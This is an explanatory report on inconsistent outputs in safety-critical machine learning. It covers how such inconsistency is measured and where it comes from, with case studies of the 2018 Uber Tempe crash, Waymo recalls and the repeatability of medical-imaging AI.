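# Inconsistent outputs in safety-critical machine learning and how to detect them

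## What output inconsistency is and how it is measured

A machine learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Carmakers use them to find pedestrians in camera images, and hospitals use them to flag suspicious scans. These uses are called safety-critical because a wrong output can injure or kill someone. Output inconsistency is a change in a model's output when nothing relevant to the decision has changed. For example, the same software might read the same chest X-ray as normal in the morning and abnormal in the afternoon.

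Under that definition, someone has to decide which differences between inputs are relevant before anyone can count inconsistencies. A car that brakes earlier in the rain is behaving sensibly because wet roads lengthen stopping distances, but if its software labels someone a pedestrian in sunshine and a signpost in rain, it is inconsistent, since the weather does not change what the person is. The decision can be hard. If one patient reports "crushing" chest pain and another reports "tightness", they may be using different words for the same symptom, or the difference may be medically relevant.

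Inconsistency is also different from error. A program that sent every patient home would be consistent, but it would endanger patients who needed care. If two outputs answer the same yes/no question differently, however, one of them must be wrong, and an observer can see that without knowing the right answer. This makes inconsistency attractive as a warning sign when the right answer becomes known late or never.

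### Five kinds of inconsistency

The simplest way to measure inconsistency is to compare two runs on the same input. *Hierarchical Reasoning Gates for Multimodal Large Language Models in Dental Image Interpretation* ran a multimodal model (one that accepts images and text) twice on the same dental images. The two runs always agreed on which side of the mouth a tooth was on, but under one of the three prompts they agreed on the tooth's apparent relationship to nearby anatomy for only 52.5% of images. By contrast, the system in *Automated interstitial lung abnormalities detection at CT*, which scores CT scans for changes that can be early signs of lung scarring, always gives the same scan the same score.

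Two inputs can also differ in a way that should not matter. In *Probing the Reliability of Driving VLMs*, Chang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked vision-language models, which answer questions about images, multiple-choice questions about traffic scenes, then shuffled the answer options and asked again. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was right 76.2% of the time on a single try but picked the right option in every round only 66.1% of the time. CogVLM, a weaker model, scored 53.1% and 29.3% on the same two measures. Both models are now old. Researchers studying medical triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, have similarly examined what happens when a patient words the same symptoms differently.

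A car's software receives a stream of images and can classify the same object differently from one moment to the next, as happened before an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Some outputs should change, because pedestrians move, so a fair test has to distinguish changes in an object's position from changes in its classification.

Developers also update their models, and a new version may give a different output for the same case. *Beyond overall accuracy*, a paper on AI that screens chest X-rays for tuberculosis, describes a comparison of two versions of software from the company Lunit. The median score for the same patients rose from 0.35 with the old version to 0.61 with the new one. If a clinic had kept its old cut-off, specificity, the share of people without the disease whom the software correctly clears, would have fallen from 45.8% to 23.1%. For every 1,000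 people without tuberculosis, false alarms would have risen from about 540 to about 770.

The last kind of inconsistency is between a model's written reasoning and its action. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, takes in images and text and outputs an action such as a driving path, often with written reasoning that can contradict it. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, collected scenes in which a model's reasoning included a definite move left or right, and checked whether its path ended on that side. The path matched the stated direction in 71 of 155 scenes for NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5, about the rate expected by chance, and in 187 of 202 for AutoVLA, another driving model.

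The Alpamayo figure probably needs some caution, because many of the model's statements concern small nudges around an obstacle, and a nudge to the left on a road that bends right could still end up on the right. AutoVLA scores well because its stated reasoning and its path usually agree, but the content of that reasoning does not seem to affect the path very much. When Manalu and colleagues edited the reasoning to state a different manoeuvre, the path moved much less than when they deleted the text.

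### Where the variation comes from

Many of these models compute a score first, and a rule then turns the score into a decision. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate, 2026) gives the usual rule for a yes/no question: if f(x) is the model's estimated probability that the answer for case x is yes, the output is yes when f(x) ≥ 1/2 and no otherwise. A small change in the score therefore flips the output only when the score is already close to 1/2. A shift from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the output from no to yes, but a shift of the same size would not change the output for a case that scored 0.90.

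Some output variation is deliberate. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It gives each possible next token a score z, then draws one at random with probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is a setting called the temperature. Lower temperatures favor the highest-scoring tokens more strongly. If there are only two possible tokens and their scores differ by 1, the model draws the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at T = 1 and 88% of the time at T = 0.5, and its probability approaches 100% as T approaches zero. In driving models, this random sampling can make the actions less consistent with the stated reasoning. According to *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026), raising the temperature of the reasoning in two Alpamayo models damaged the match between reasoning and action significantly more than it damaged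 the actions themselves.

Outputs can vary even when the temperature is set to zero, because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that is common in language models. Just above 1, the numbers this format can represent are about 0.0078 apart. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half that gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1.0 first gives a number that rounds back to 1.0, and so does adding 0.0027 afterward.

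Graphics chips split long sums across many parallel units, and the split depends on the hardware and on how many requests the server processes together. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a model on one set-up gave "know" a 49.75% probability of being the next word and "have" 43.91%. On another set-up it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, and the two answers diverged. The researchers also ran a small reasoning model on 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. Across these combinations, its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest with 30 problems, had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points in bfloat16 and zero in 32-bit arithmetic.

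*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) measured how close a small open model's top two scores were when batching changed its preferred next token. The study ran the same text alone and in a batch of 32, and compared the preferred token at 32,640 steps. It changed at 62 steps (0.19%), all among the 4.3% of steps where the top two scores were within 0.05 of each other. Rerunning the text alone under identical conditions changed nothing. This source of variation therefore isn't random in the usual sense, although a user who can't see what else the server is processing might as well treat it as random. Small changes also add up over a long answer, because each new token depends on the ones before it. On a set of school mathematics problems, 53.8% of the generated answers differed somewhere between the two conditions, before any attempt at a fix.

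Training also introduces variation. A neural network starts from random numbers, so a different random seed leads to a different finished model. Banerjee and colleagues discuss the result as "predictive multiplicity", in which models with nearly equal accuracy disagree about individual cases. Two hospitals could train the same design on the same records, get the same overall accuracy, and give the same patient opposite results. Updating a model can cause a similar problem. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) traces this problem in image classifiers to small margins between classes, which let a slight shift in the decision boundary turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

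Finally, the equipment that produces the model's input may change, as when a car gets a new camera or the lens on its old one gets dirty. A UK survey, *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, covered 498 breast-screening machines, most of those in the national programme. It found a range of image-processing versions, settings, dose levels and physical parts, all of which can alter how an image of the same breast looks. The audit did not measure how much these differences change any AI's output.

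### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure is the flip rate, the share of input pairs that should get the same output but do not:

flip rate = (pairs with different outputs) / (all pairs that should match)

Chang and colleagues use a version of the flip rate for a single question, the probability that randomly reordering the options changes the model's top answer. A flip rate means little without its test conditions. Using the same model on the same chip, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching changed the scores at more than half of all steps when the text was 256 tokens long but at none when it was 512 tokens long, so testing only at 512 would have missed the problem.

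When a model is updated, the harmful flips are those that turn a right answer into a wrong one. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) defines the negative flip rate as the probability that the new model is wrong given that the old one was right. Suppose an update raises the number of correct answers on 1,000 cases from 800 to 850. The update could have fixed 50 cases and broken none, for a negative flip rate of 0%, or fixed 90 and broken 40, for a rate of 5%. In one of Sheng and Lu's examples, an older Qwen model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, and its successor named the howler monkey.

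*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives a consistency score for many runs of the same task. The score is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, averaged over tasks. A model that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1 on it, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. The score for a task equals 1 minus twice the flip rate, because two independent runs end differently with probability 2p(1 − p).

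None of these measures allows for luck. Two runs that each say "healthy" 95% of the time will agree on most patients even if neither has looked at the scan. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of inputs on which the runs agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each run outputs yes. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

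A model's accuracy only partly determines its consistency. Suppose a model makes a yes/no diagnosis for 1,000 patients, twice, and is 90% accurate each time. Each run gets 100 patients wrong. The runs disagree about a patient exactly when one is wrong and the other is right, so the number of disagreements depends on how many mistakes the runs share. The kappa column assumes each run says yes to half of the patients, which makes pₑ = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5.

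| Patients both runs get wrong | Patients on whom the runs disagree | Observed agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 50 | 100 | 90% | 0.80 |
| 10 | 180 | 82% | 0.64 |
| 0 | 200 | 80% | 0.60 |

The third row shows what to expect if the runs make mistakes independently. In the last row, the calculation is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. All four rows are compatible with 90% accuracy, so a hospital that knows only the accuracy cannot tell whether a second run would change the answer for no patients or for one in five.

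Kappa is known to depend heavily on how common a yes is. Suppose instead that 100 of the 1,000 patients are ill, and that each run finds a different 50 of them and wrongly flags a different 50 healthy people. Both runs are still 90% accurate and still disagree on 200 patients. But chance agreement is now 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so kappa is −0.11, slightly worse than chance. That low score is arguably right, since the two runs never flagged the same person. In other cases, the same effect can make kappa low even when agreement is decent. The human raters in the dental study agreed with each other and with the reference answers on 78% to 84% of tooth angles, yet Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's for more than two raters, was only 0.168. Gwet's AC1, which handles uneven categories better, was 0.756 on the same data. It seems safest to report raw agreement next to any kappa.

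Some outputs are quantities, such as a tumour's diameter or the distance to the car ahead, and asking whether two of them match exactly is not very useful. The usual tool here is the 95% limits of agreement, from a method called Bland–Altman analysis. For each case, take the difference between the two measurements. If d is the mean of these differences and s is their standard deviation, the limits are:

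d ± 1.96 × s

About 95% of the differences between paired measurements should fall within the limits of agreement, if the differences roughly follow a bell curve. For example, if two readings of fluid volume differ by 10 ml on average, with a standard deviation of 40 ml, the limits run from −68 ml to 88 ml. A doctor can then judge whether a gap of 88 ml would change the treatment. *VisionMetric Suite for periocular measurement in ophthalmic plastic surgery* applies this method to software that measures eyelids and brows, and reports narrower limits between repeated uses of the software than between the software and manual measurement.

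Another common measure for quantities is the intraclass correlation (ICC), roughly the share of total variation that comes from real differences between patients. It has a maximum of 1 and no units, so a doctor cannot tell from it how uncertain a measurement is in millilitres.

All of these statistics need to be reported with what stayed the same between measurements. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* (Shyr, Ren and colleagues, 2025) adopts a distinction from draft guidance by the US Food and Drug Administration. Repeatability is agreement between measurements under the same conditions, while reproducibility is agreement under different conditions that the tester specified in advance, such as another user, scanner or site. The distinction can change the result a good deal. In *Quantitative estimation of pleural effusion volume on chest radiography*,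 an AI model estimated the fluid around patients' lungs with an ICC of 0.99 within a session and 0.88 between sessions. The lower figure is about as good as the two radiologists' ICCs when they repeated their own estimates (0.87 and 0.91).

Free text needs one more step, because two diagnoses can use different words and mean the same thing. Shyr and colleagues ran three language models 100 times on each of 608 medical cases under each of five prompts. They converted each answer into a vector representing its meaning and measured the average similarity between vectors. Similarity across runs of one prompt gave repeatability, and similarity across prompts gave reproducibility. For ChatGPT-4 on exam questions, where doctors had already marked the answers, reproducibility had no significant association with a correct diagnosis, and repeatability had one under only one of the five prompts. The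 smallest model, Llama 3.2-1B, had the highest reproducibility. These models are old, but the result fits the 1,000-patient calculation and is a reason not to read a high consistency score as a sign of quality.

### The gap in current models

Inconsistency might disappear as models improve, since there are fewer mistakes to disagree about as accuracy approaches 100%. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested this in November 2026 on 18 recent models, using 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting mugs in a photograph. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants that need the same skill but may have a different correct answer.

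The researchers sampled six answers to each question. If c of the six are right, the chance that four drawn at random are all right is C(c,4) / C(6,4), where C(n,4) is the number of ways to choose four items from n. By this harsh standard, a model that gets five of the six right scores only 5/15, or 33%, although its single-try accuracy is 83%. The score for the family is the product of these chances across its four questions, which is the probability of getting all 16 answers right.

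The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try. On the family measure they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Small differences in single-try accuracy became large ones on the family measure, where Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 29.4 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 6.6 points on a single try.

Some of this drop comes from multiplying probabilities. If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get 16 answers in a row right only about 61% of the time. The best models do much better than that, so their errors must cluster on particular questions. Kelly and colleagues found that, averaged over all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on all six tries, and half from questions it got right on some tries and wrong on others.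 Only the second half is inconsistency between repeated runs, but much of the first half looks like inconsistency between nearly identical inputs. In most of the families where one of the top 12 models made an error, it did so on only one question and answered the other three correctly every time.

The test probably overstates how often models get easy questions wrong in general, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had answered incorrectly. A single human got 90.8% of the original questions right, below the best models' single-try scores, but nobody measured how consistent the humans were.

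The evidence on the trend is mixed. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on customer-service and general-assistant tasks, and found that reliability had improved only a little while accuracy rose quickly. Newer results are more encouraging. The family score rose from 83.4% to 92.4% between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and from 49.7% to 73.7% between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2. The two studies don't strictly conflict, because they use different tasks and measures, but the newer results suggest that the gap may not be fixed.

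Progress may be slower on images, which matter most in cars and scanners. In Kelly and colleagues' test, 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. Letting a model reason for longer did little to reduce these errors. Going from low to high reasoning effort raised Gemini 4 Carbon's family score by 42.4 percentage points on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but by only 3.1 points on vision tasks.

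## How inconsistent outputs have led to failures on the road

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within stated limits, such as a mapped area or a top speed. It works in steps, each using the output of the step before. If one output changes for no good reason, the effect on the car depends on what the later steps do with it.

### From detection to braking

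Public documents describe this chain in unusual detail for the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on March 18, 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents, obtained the car's recorded data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), explains how the system worked.

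The vehicle first detected objects with a lidar unit on its roof, which measured distances with laser light, and with radars and cameras that covered the same surroundings. The ADS tracked each detected object, calculated its heading and speed, and classified it as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", meaning unknown. When combining sensor data, it prioritised some sensors over others and favoured recent observations.

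The ADS then predicted each object's path. It usually assigned the object a goal based on its label. For example, it normally expected a vehicle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane. The ADS combined this goal with the object's tracking history (the places where it had already detected the object) to generate several possible paths. If a predicted path crossed the car's own, the ADS changed the car's speed or steering, or began emergency measures.

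This design depended heavily on stable labels. Whenever an object's label changed, the ADS discarded the tracking history and treated the object as new. It could not tell from a single position whether the object was moving, so it based its prediction on the object's goal alone. An object newly labeled "other" had no goal, so the ADS assumed it would stay where it was and did not count it as an obstacle unless it was directly in the car's path.

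The ADS also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, because Uber had not designed it to expect jaywalking. It could still predict that such a person would cross the road, but only from their observed movement and only while it kept labelling them a pedestrian.

### The Tempe crash

The victim, a 49-year-old woman, was pushing a bicycle across a multi-lane road from left to right, at night and away from any crosswalk. The car was approaching at about 44 mph (20 m/s). It had been driving itself for 19 minutes, and an Uber employee in the driver's seat was supposed to take over in an emergency. Radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 m) away. The table below summarizes the NTSB's record of what happened next.

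| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
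| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The ADS never labelled her a pedestrian, and its outputs were clearly inconsistent because she was the same person walking across the same road throughout.

The right-hand column shows the effect of each change. At 4.2 seconds the label became "vehicle", and the ADS lost the history and predicted a static path. The label then lasted 0.3 seconds, long enough for the ADS to predict movement, but it predicted that she would move as a vehicle would, along the lane and past the car. The same thing happened after the label became "bicycle" at 2.6 seconds. The ADS therefore switched between predicting that she would stay still and predicting that she would travel up the road. Both predictions were wrong, and neither path crossed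 the car's.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, she was partly in the car's lane. The ADS labelled her "other" and so treated her as static. It planned to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking toward. By 1.2 seconds that plan no longer worked, and the ADS detected an emergency for the first time.

It then did nothing for one second. Uber had designed the ADS to suppress braking for that long in an emergency while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or while the operator took over. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or a change in braking faster than 5 m/s³. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical report from the same investigation, Uber added the delay because it worried about false alarms, which could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The operator received no alert when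 the delay began.

When the second was up, the ADS checked whether braking within its limits could still prevent the collision. Braking could not, and Uber had not designed the ADS to brake hard just to make an impact less severe, so 0.2 seconds before impact the ADS sounded an alert and started a plan to slow down gradually. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

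The label changes may help explain the braking delay. An ADS that keeps changing its interpretation of a scene will probably raise more false alarms, which gives its designers a reason to make it wait before acting. The NTSB did not draw this connection, and Uber's false alarms could have had other sources.

### An estimate of the lost stopping distance

A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, which is not one of the agency's findings, shows how much the early seconds mattered. Suppose the ADS had predicted a crossing path 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car was 243 feet (74 m) from the crash site and travelling at about 20 m/s. Suppose also that it had braked within its own limits, with deceleration rising by 5 m/s² each second until it reached 7 m/s².

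- Time to reach full braking: 7 / 5 = 1.4 s
- Distance covered in that time: 20 × 1.4 − (5 × 1.4³) / 6 ≈ 25.7 m
- Speed at the end of it: 20 − (5 × 1.4²) / 2 = 15.1 m/s
- Distance from there to a stop: 15.1² / (2 × 7) ≈ 16.3 m

The total is about 42 m, so the car would have stopped about 32 m short of her. A second of suppressed braking would have added 20 m, and the car would still have stopped 12 m short. The suppression would probably not have started, because stopping within 74 m requires a deceleration of only about 3 m/s², which was not an emergency under Uber's definition.

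By the same arithmetic, the ADS needed a correct prediction by about 3.3 seconds before impact with the suppression included, or about 2.3 seconds without it. The first deadline passed while the label was switching between "vehicle" and "other", and the second passed soon after the label became "bicycle".

When the ADS recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was roughly 21 m from the pedestrian and needed about 40 m to stop. The suppression then used up the last second, but even if the ADS had started braking at once within its limits, the car would have hit her at about 35 mph instead of 39. Most of the opportunity to slow down had been lost before the ADS recognised the emergency.

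Stable labels might not have saved her. The estimate assumes a correct prediction, and a stable label could still have been wrong. If the ADS had classified her as a vehicle for the full 5.6 seconds, it would have kept a history of her sideways movement, but it would also have kept predicting that she would drive up the road. It is unclear which would have influenced the predicted path more. A stable "pedestrian" label would have been much more useful, since the ADS could then have predicted a crossing from her observed movement. The NTSB gave three reasons for the failed prediction: the ADS never classified her correctly, it dropped the history of objects whose labels changed, and it could not assign anyone the goal of jaywalking.

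Uber later changed the last two, so that its ADS kept an object's previous locations when the label changed and could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk. Uber also removed the one-second suppression, allowed emergency braking even when it could only make a crash less severe, and raised the limit on how fast braking could build up from 5 to 20 m/s³. With that higher limit, braking from 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the impact speed to very roughly 25 mph, by the same method as above.

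Uber reported no increase in false alarms after these changes, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, down from 45 mph before the crash. Its report is therefore fairly weak evidence that the original worry was misplaced.

Uber also replayed the crash in simulation with software from September 2018. The new version classified the woman as a pedestrian at about 88 m, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and began braking in time to avoid her. This suggests that the combined changes worked. It does not show what effect keeping the tracking history had by itself, because the new software also classified her correctly.

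### Causes beyond the software

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because she was looking at her phone. Footage from inside the car showed her looking down toward the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Video-streaming records showed that her account was playing a television show for the whole trip. She looked down 6 seconds before impact and up again about 1 second before. An attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

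The NTSB also listed failures by Uber that contributed to the crash, including inadequate risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators. About five months earlier, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. It had cameras that could have caught operators using their phones, but supervisors rarely reviewed the footage. Uber also did too little about automation complacency, people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that rarely fails. Other contributing factors were the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

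The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, but Uber's set-up switched it off whenever the ADS was driving, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movement, assuming the driver did not respond. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. These figures are probably optimistic because the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. However, in closed-course tests by Thatcham Research, the standard car also avoided a dummy or slowed down a lot before hitting it.

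Output inconsistency was therefore one failure among several, and a better safeguard at any of several points might have prevented the death. The failure was also foreseeable, since Uber trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers and they told investigators that they encountered them. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times before the crash, which shows that a weakness of this kind can persist for a long time without killing anyone. The NTSB expected an experimental system to misclassify objects, but it criticized Uber for removing or weakening the layers of protection that should have made such mistakes survivable. Separate runtime checks on an ADS's tracking could be one such layer.

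### Waymo and stopped school buses

The more recent examples come mainly from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. In the US, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, and wait until the signals end. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses but then drove on too early.

Waymo gives its explanation in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Waymo had designed its software to avoid holding up priority vehicles such as buses. A release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. Afterward, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved off to clear the path.

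The first known case was on September 22, when a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph and then passed a school bus whose stop arm was still out. Waymo identified the cause in October and installed a fix on all affected vehicles between November 5 and 17. On December 10 it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions linked to the behaviour.

The output inconsistency was in the driving decision and, as far as the filing shows, not in the recognition of objects. The bus's signals were still on, so nothing justified changing from "stop" to "go". Behaviour was also inconsistent between software versions, because the feature for priority vehicles existed before August and had not caused this behaviour. Unlike in Tempe, the failure did not require flickering labels. A single wrong inference about what the bus driver intended was enough, and the software might well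 have made the same mistake every time the scene was replayed.

In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman pointed out that if the behaviour was new, Waymo's validation had missed it, and the company's long record of earlier driving would be weaker evidence of safety because the cars had been running different software. Waymo itself says the behaviour was new, so the argument seems strong for this hazard. It is weaker as a criticism of the whole record, since an update can make a car worse around school buses and better elsewhere.

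After the fix, an outwardly similar incident in Austin, Texas, on January 12, 2026, had a different immediate cause. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. An empty Waymo car travelling in the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up students. The car then sent a message asking a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

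The wrong answer was a human error. The bus's signals stayed the same, but the car changed its decision because it had received new information that would have been relevant if true, so it is better not to count this case as output inconsistency in the model. The more serious weakness seems to be that one mistaken reply was enough to make a correctly stopped car move. Uber and Waymo both relied on a person to back up uncertain software, but the person in Tempe was not watching, and the person in Austin, who was working from another state, answered incorrectly.

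Waymo's school-bus problem was still unresolved in late 2026. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), NHTSA announced a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles on November 9 because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Austin's school district had documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Schools in Atlanta had recorded six more.

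A recall query examines whether a remedy was adequate and does not establish that it failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that NHTSA kept the total number of incidents confidential and that Waymo said it had received no citations since March. Waymo's claim and NHTSA's statement could both be true if most of the later incidents happened between November 2025 and March 2026, or if some violations never led to a citation. The later incidents may also have different causes. The January case involved a remote assistant's mistake, which a change to the car's priorities would not have prevented, so the number of incidents after the fix cannot by itself show whether the original inconsistency persisted.

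### Hazards detected but not avoided

Waymo's next recall shows why it helps to distinguish inconsistency from other faults. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected that the water might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but still drove into it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as the possibility that a car would slow but not stop when it detected such water on a higher-speed road. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. While Waymo worked on a permanent remedy, it restricted where and when its cars could drive if there was a raised risk of flooding on faster roads.

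Nothing in that account suggests that the outputs were inconsistent. The detection was correct and showed no sign of changing from one moment to the next, but the response was wrong. If the car responded that way every time, running the same scene twice and comparing the results would not have revealed the problem. Someone would have needed to decide beforehand that the car should stop for deep water, and then check whether it did.

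Other faults are harder to classify. In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 of its driving systems because, according to NHTSA (2026), the software might let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. Such a car might have failed to recognise the closure, recognised it and then changed its output, or recognised it throughout and driven on. Only the second would be output inconsistency, and telling the three apart would take a moment-by-moment record like the one from Tempe.

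## How inconsistent outputs arise in diagnosis and triage

Investigators of the Tempe crash could read the car software's moment-by-moment record, but the evidence in medicine comes mostly from experiments. Researchers give a model two versions of one patient's case and compare the outputs. Some experiments use real scans and others use exam questions about fictional patients, which affects how much they can show about harm.

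### Several images of the same patient

A photograph of the cervix can help a clinic find precancerous lesions where laboratory tests are scarce. *Improving the repeatability of deep learning models with Monte Carlo dropout* (Lemay, Hoebel and colleagues, 2022) shows two photographs, taken during the same visit, of one patient's cervix with precancerous lesions. A model meant to output a number near 0 for a normal cervix and near 1 for precancer gave 0.01 for one photograph and 0.98 for the other.

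To find out how common this was, the researchers trained models for four tasks: grading arthritis in knee X-rays, finding precancer in cervical photographs, estimating breast density from mammograms, and grading retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease that can blind premature babies. They compared each model's outputs for images of the same patient from the same visit. The table gives the share of patients who got conflicting results from the yes/no version of each model, with and without a method called Monte Carlo dropout. The last two columns give the 95% limits of agreement as a fraction of the full range of scores.

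| Task | Conflicting results, ordinary model | Conflicting results, Monte Carlo dropout | Limits of agreement, ordinary model | Limits of agreement, Monte Carlo dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee arthritis | 5% | 2% | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| Cervical precancer | 23% | 13% | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| Breast density | 22% | 19% | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Retinopathy of prematurity | 31% | 25% | 0.88 | 0.55 |

The rows are hard to compare. The knee collection had only one image per visit, so the researchers made a second by flipping it left to right. They had also trained the models on flipped images, so even 5% is a little surprising. The breast and eye images showed different views of the same organ, and the eye model had been trained on only one of those views. Only the cervical set had two photographs of the same kind from one session, so its 23% is the closest to a true repeat test.

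Dropout is normally a training technique. It switches off randomly chosen parts of a neural network at each training step, so that the network does not rely too heavily on any one of them. Developers usually turn it off once training ends. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, so that each run of the same image passes through a slightly different network, and then averages the results:

final score = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N

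Here p₁ to p_N are the scores from N runs. Lemay and colleagues used 50 runs, though the benefit levelled off after about 20.

Training rewards a classifier for certainty, so it tends to give scores far from 0.5 even when an image is ambiguous, and a slight change of lighting can then move the score from one extreme to the other. Averaging the scores of many altered networks reduces these swings. Suppose 60% of the altered networks classify one photograph as precancerous and 45% classify the other as precancerous, all with scores near 0 or 1. The averages are about 0.60 and 0.45, which are much closer together than 0.98 and 0.01 but still on opposite sides of 0.5. This may be why the method narrowed the limits of agreement by 16 percentage points on average but reduced conflicting classifications by only 7.

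The range of scores stayed about the same and accuracy rose slightly in most settings, so the method does not seem to have made scores agree by pushing them all toward the middle, which would have made them useless. But for models that predicted severity on a continuous scale, which were already fairly consistent, it brought no reliable gain, and on the eye images it raised the share of conflicting results from 16% to 47%.

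These models are several years old and the researchers trained each one only once, so the percentages are weak evidence about the products hospitals buy today.

### New scanners and new software

A change of equipment can affect every patient at once. De Vries and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of different mammography systems on artificial intelligence performance*, found that a commercial breast-screening AI's recall rate (the share of women called back for more tests) roughly tripled after a software upgrade to the mammography equipment, not the AI.

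The AI's threshold was also badly wrong for the service. Before adjustment, the AI would have recalled nearly half of the women, whereas the service had recalled 5.0%. De Vries and colleagues recalibrated the threshold, which reduced the AI's figure to 13.0%. With a separate threshold for each version of the equipment's software, the AI would have flagged 277 of the 303 cancers that screening had found.

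*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with Google's mammography AI. On past mammograms from UK screening services, the AI recalled 6.3% of women imaged on an older Hologic machine and 10.9% of those imaged on a newer one. The researchers then ran it at 12 London sites in 2023 without letting its outputs affect anyone's care, using a threshold they had set on mammograms from 2016. In roughly the first two weeks, it recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human reader recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After the researchers changed the threshold, the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

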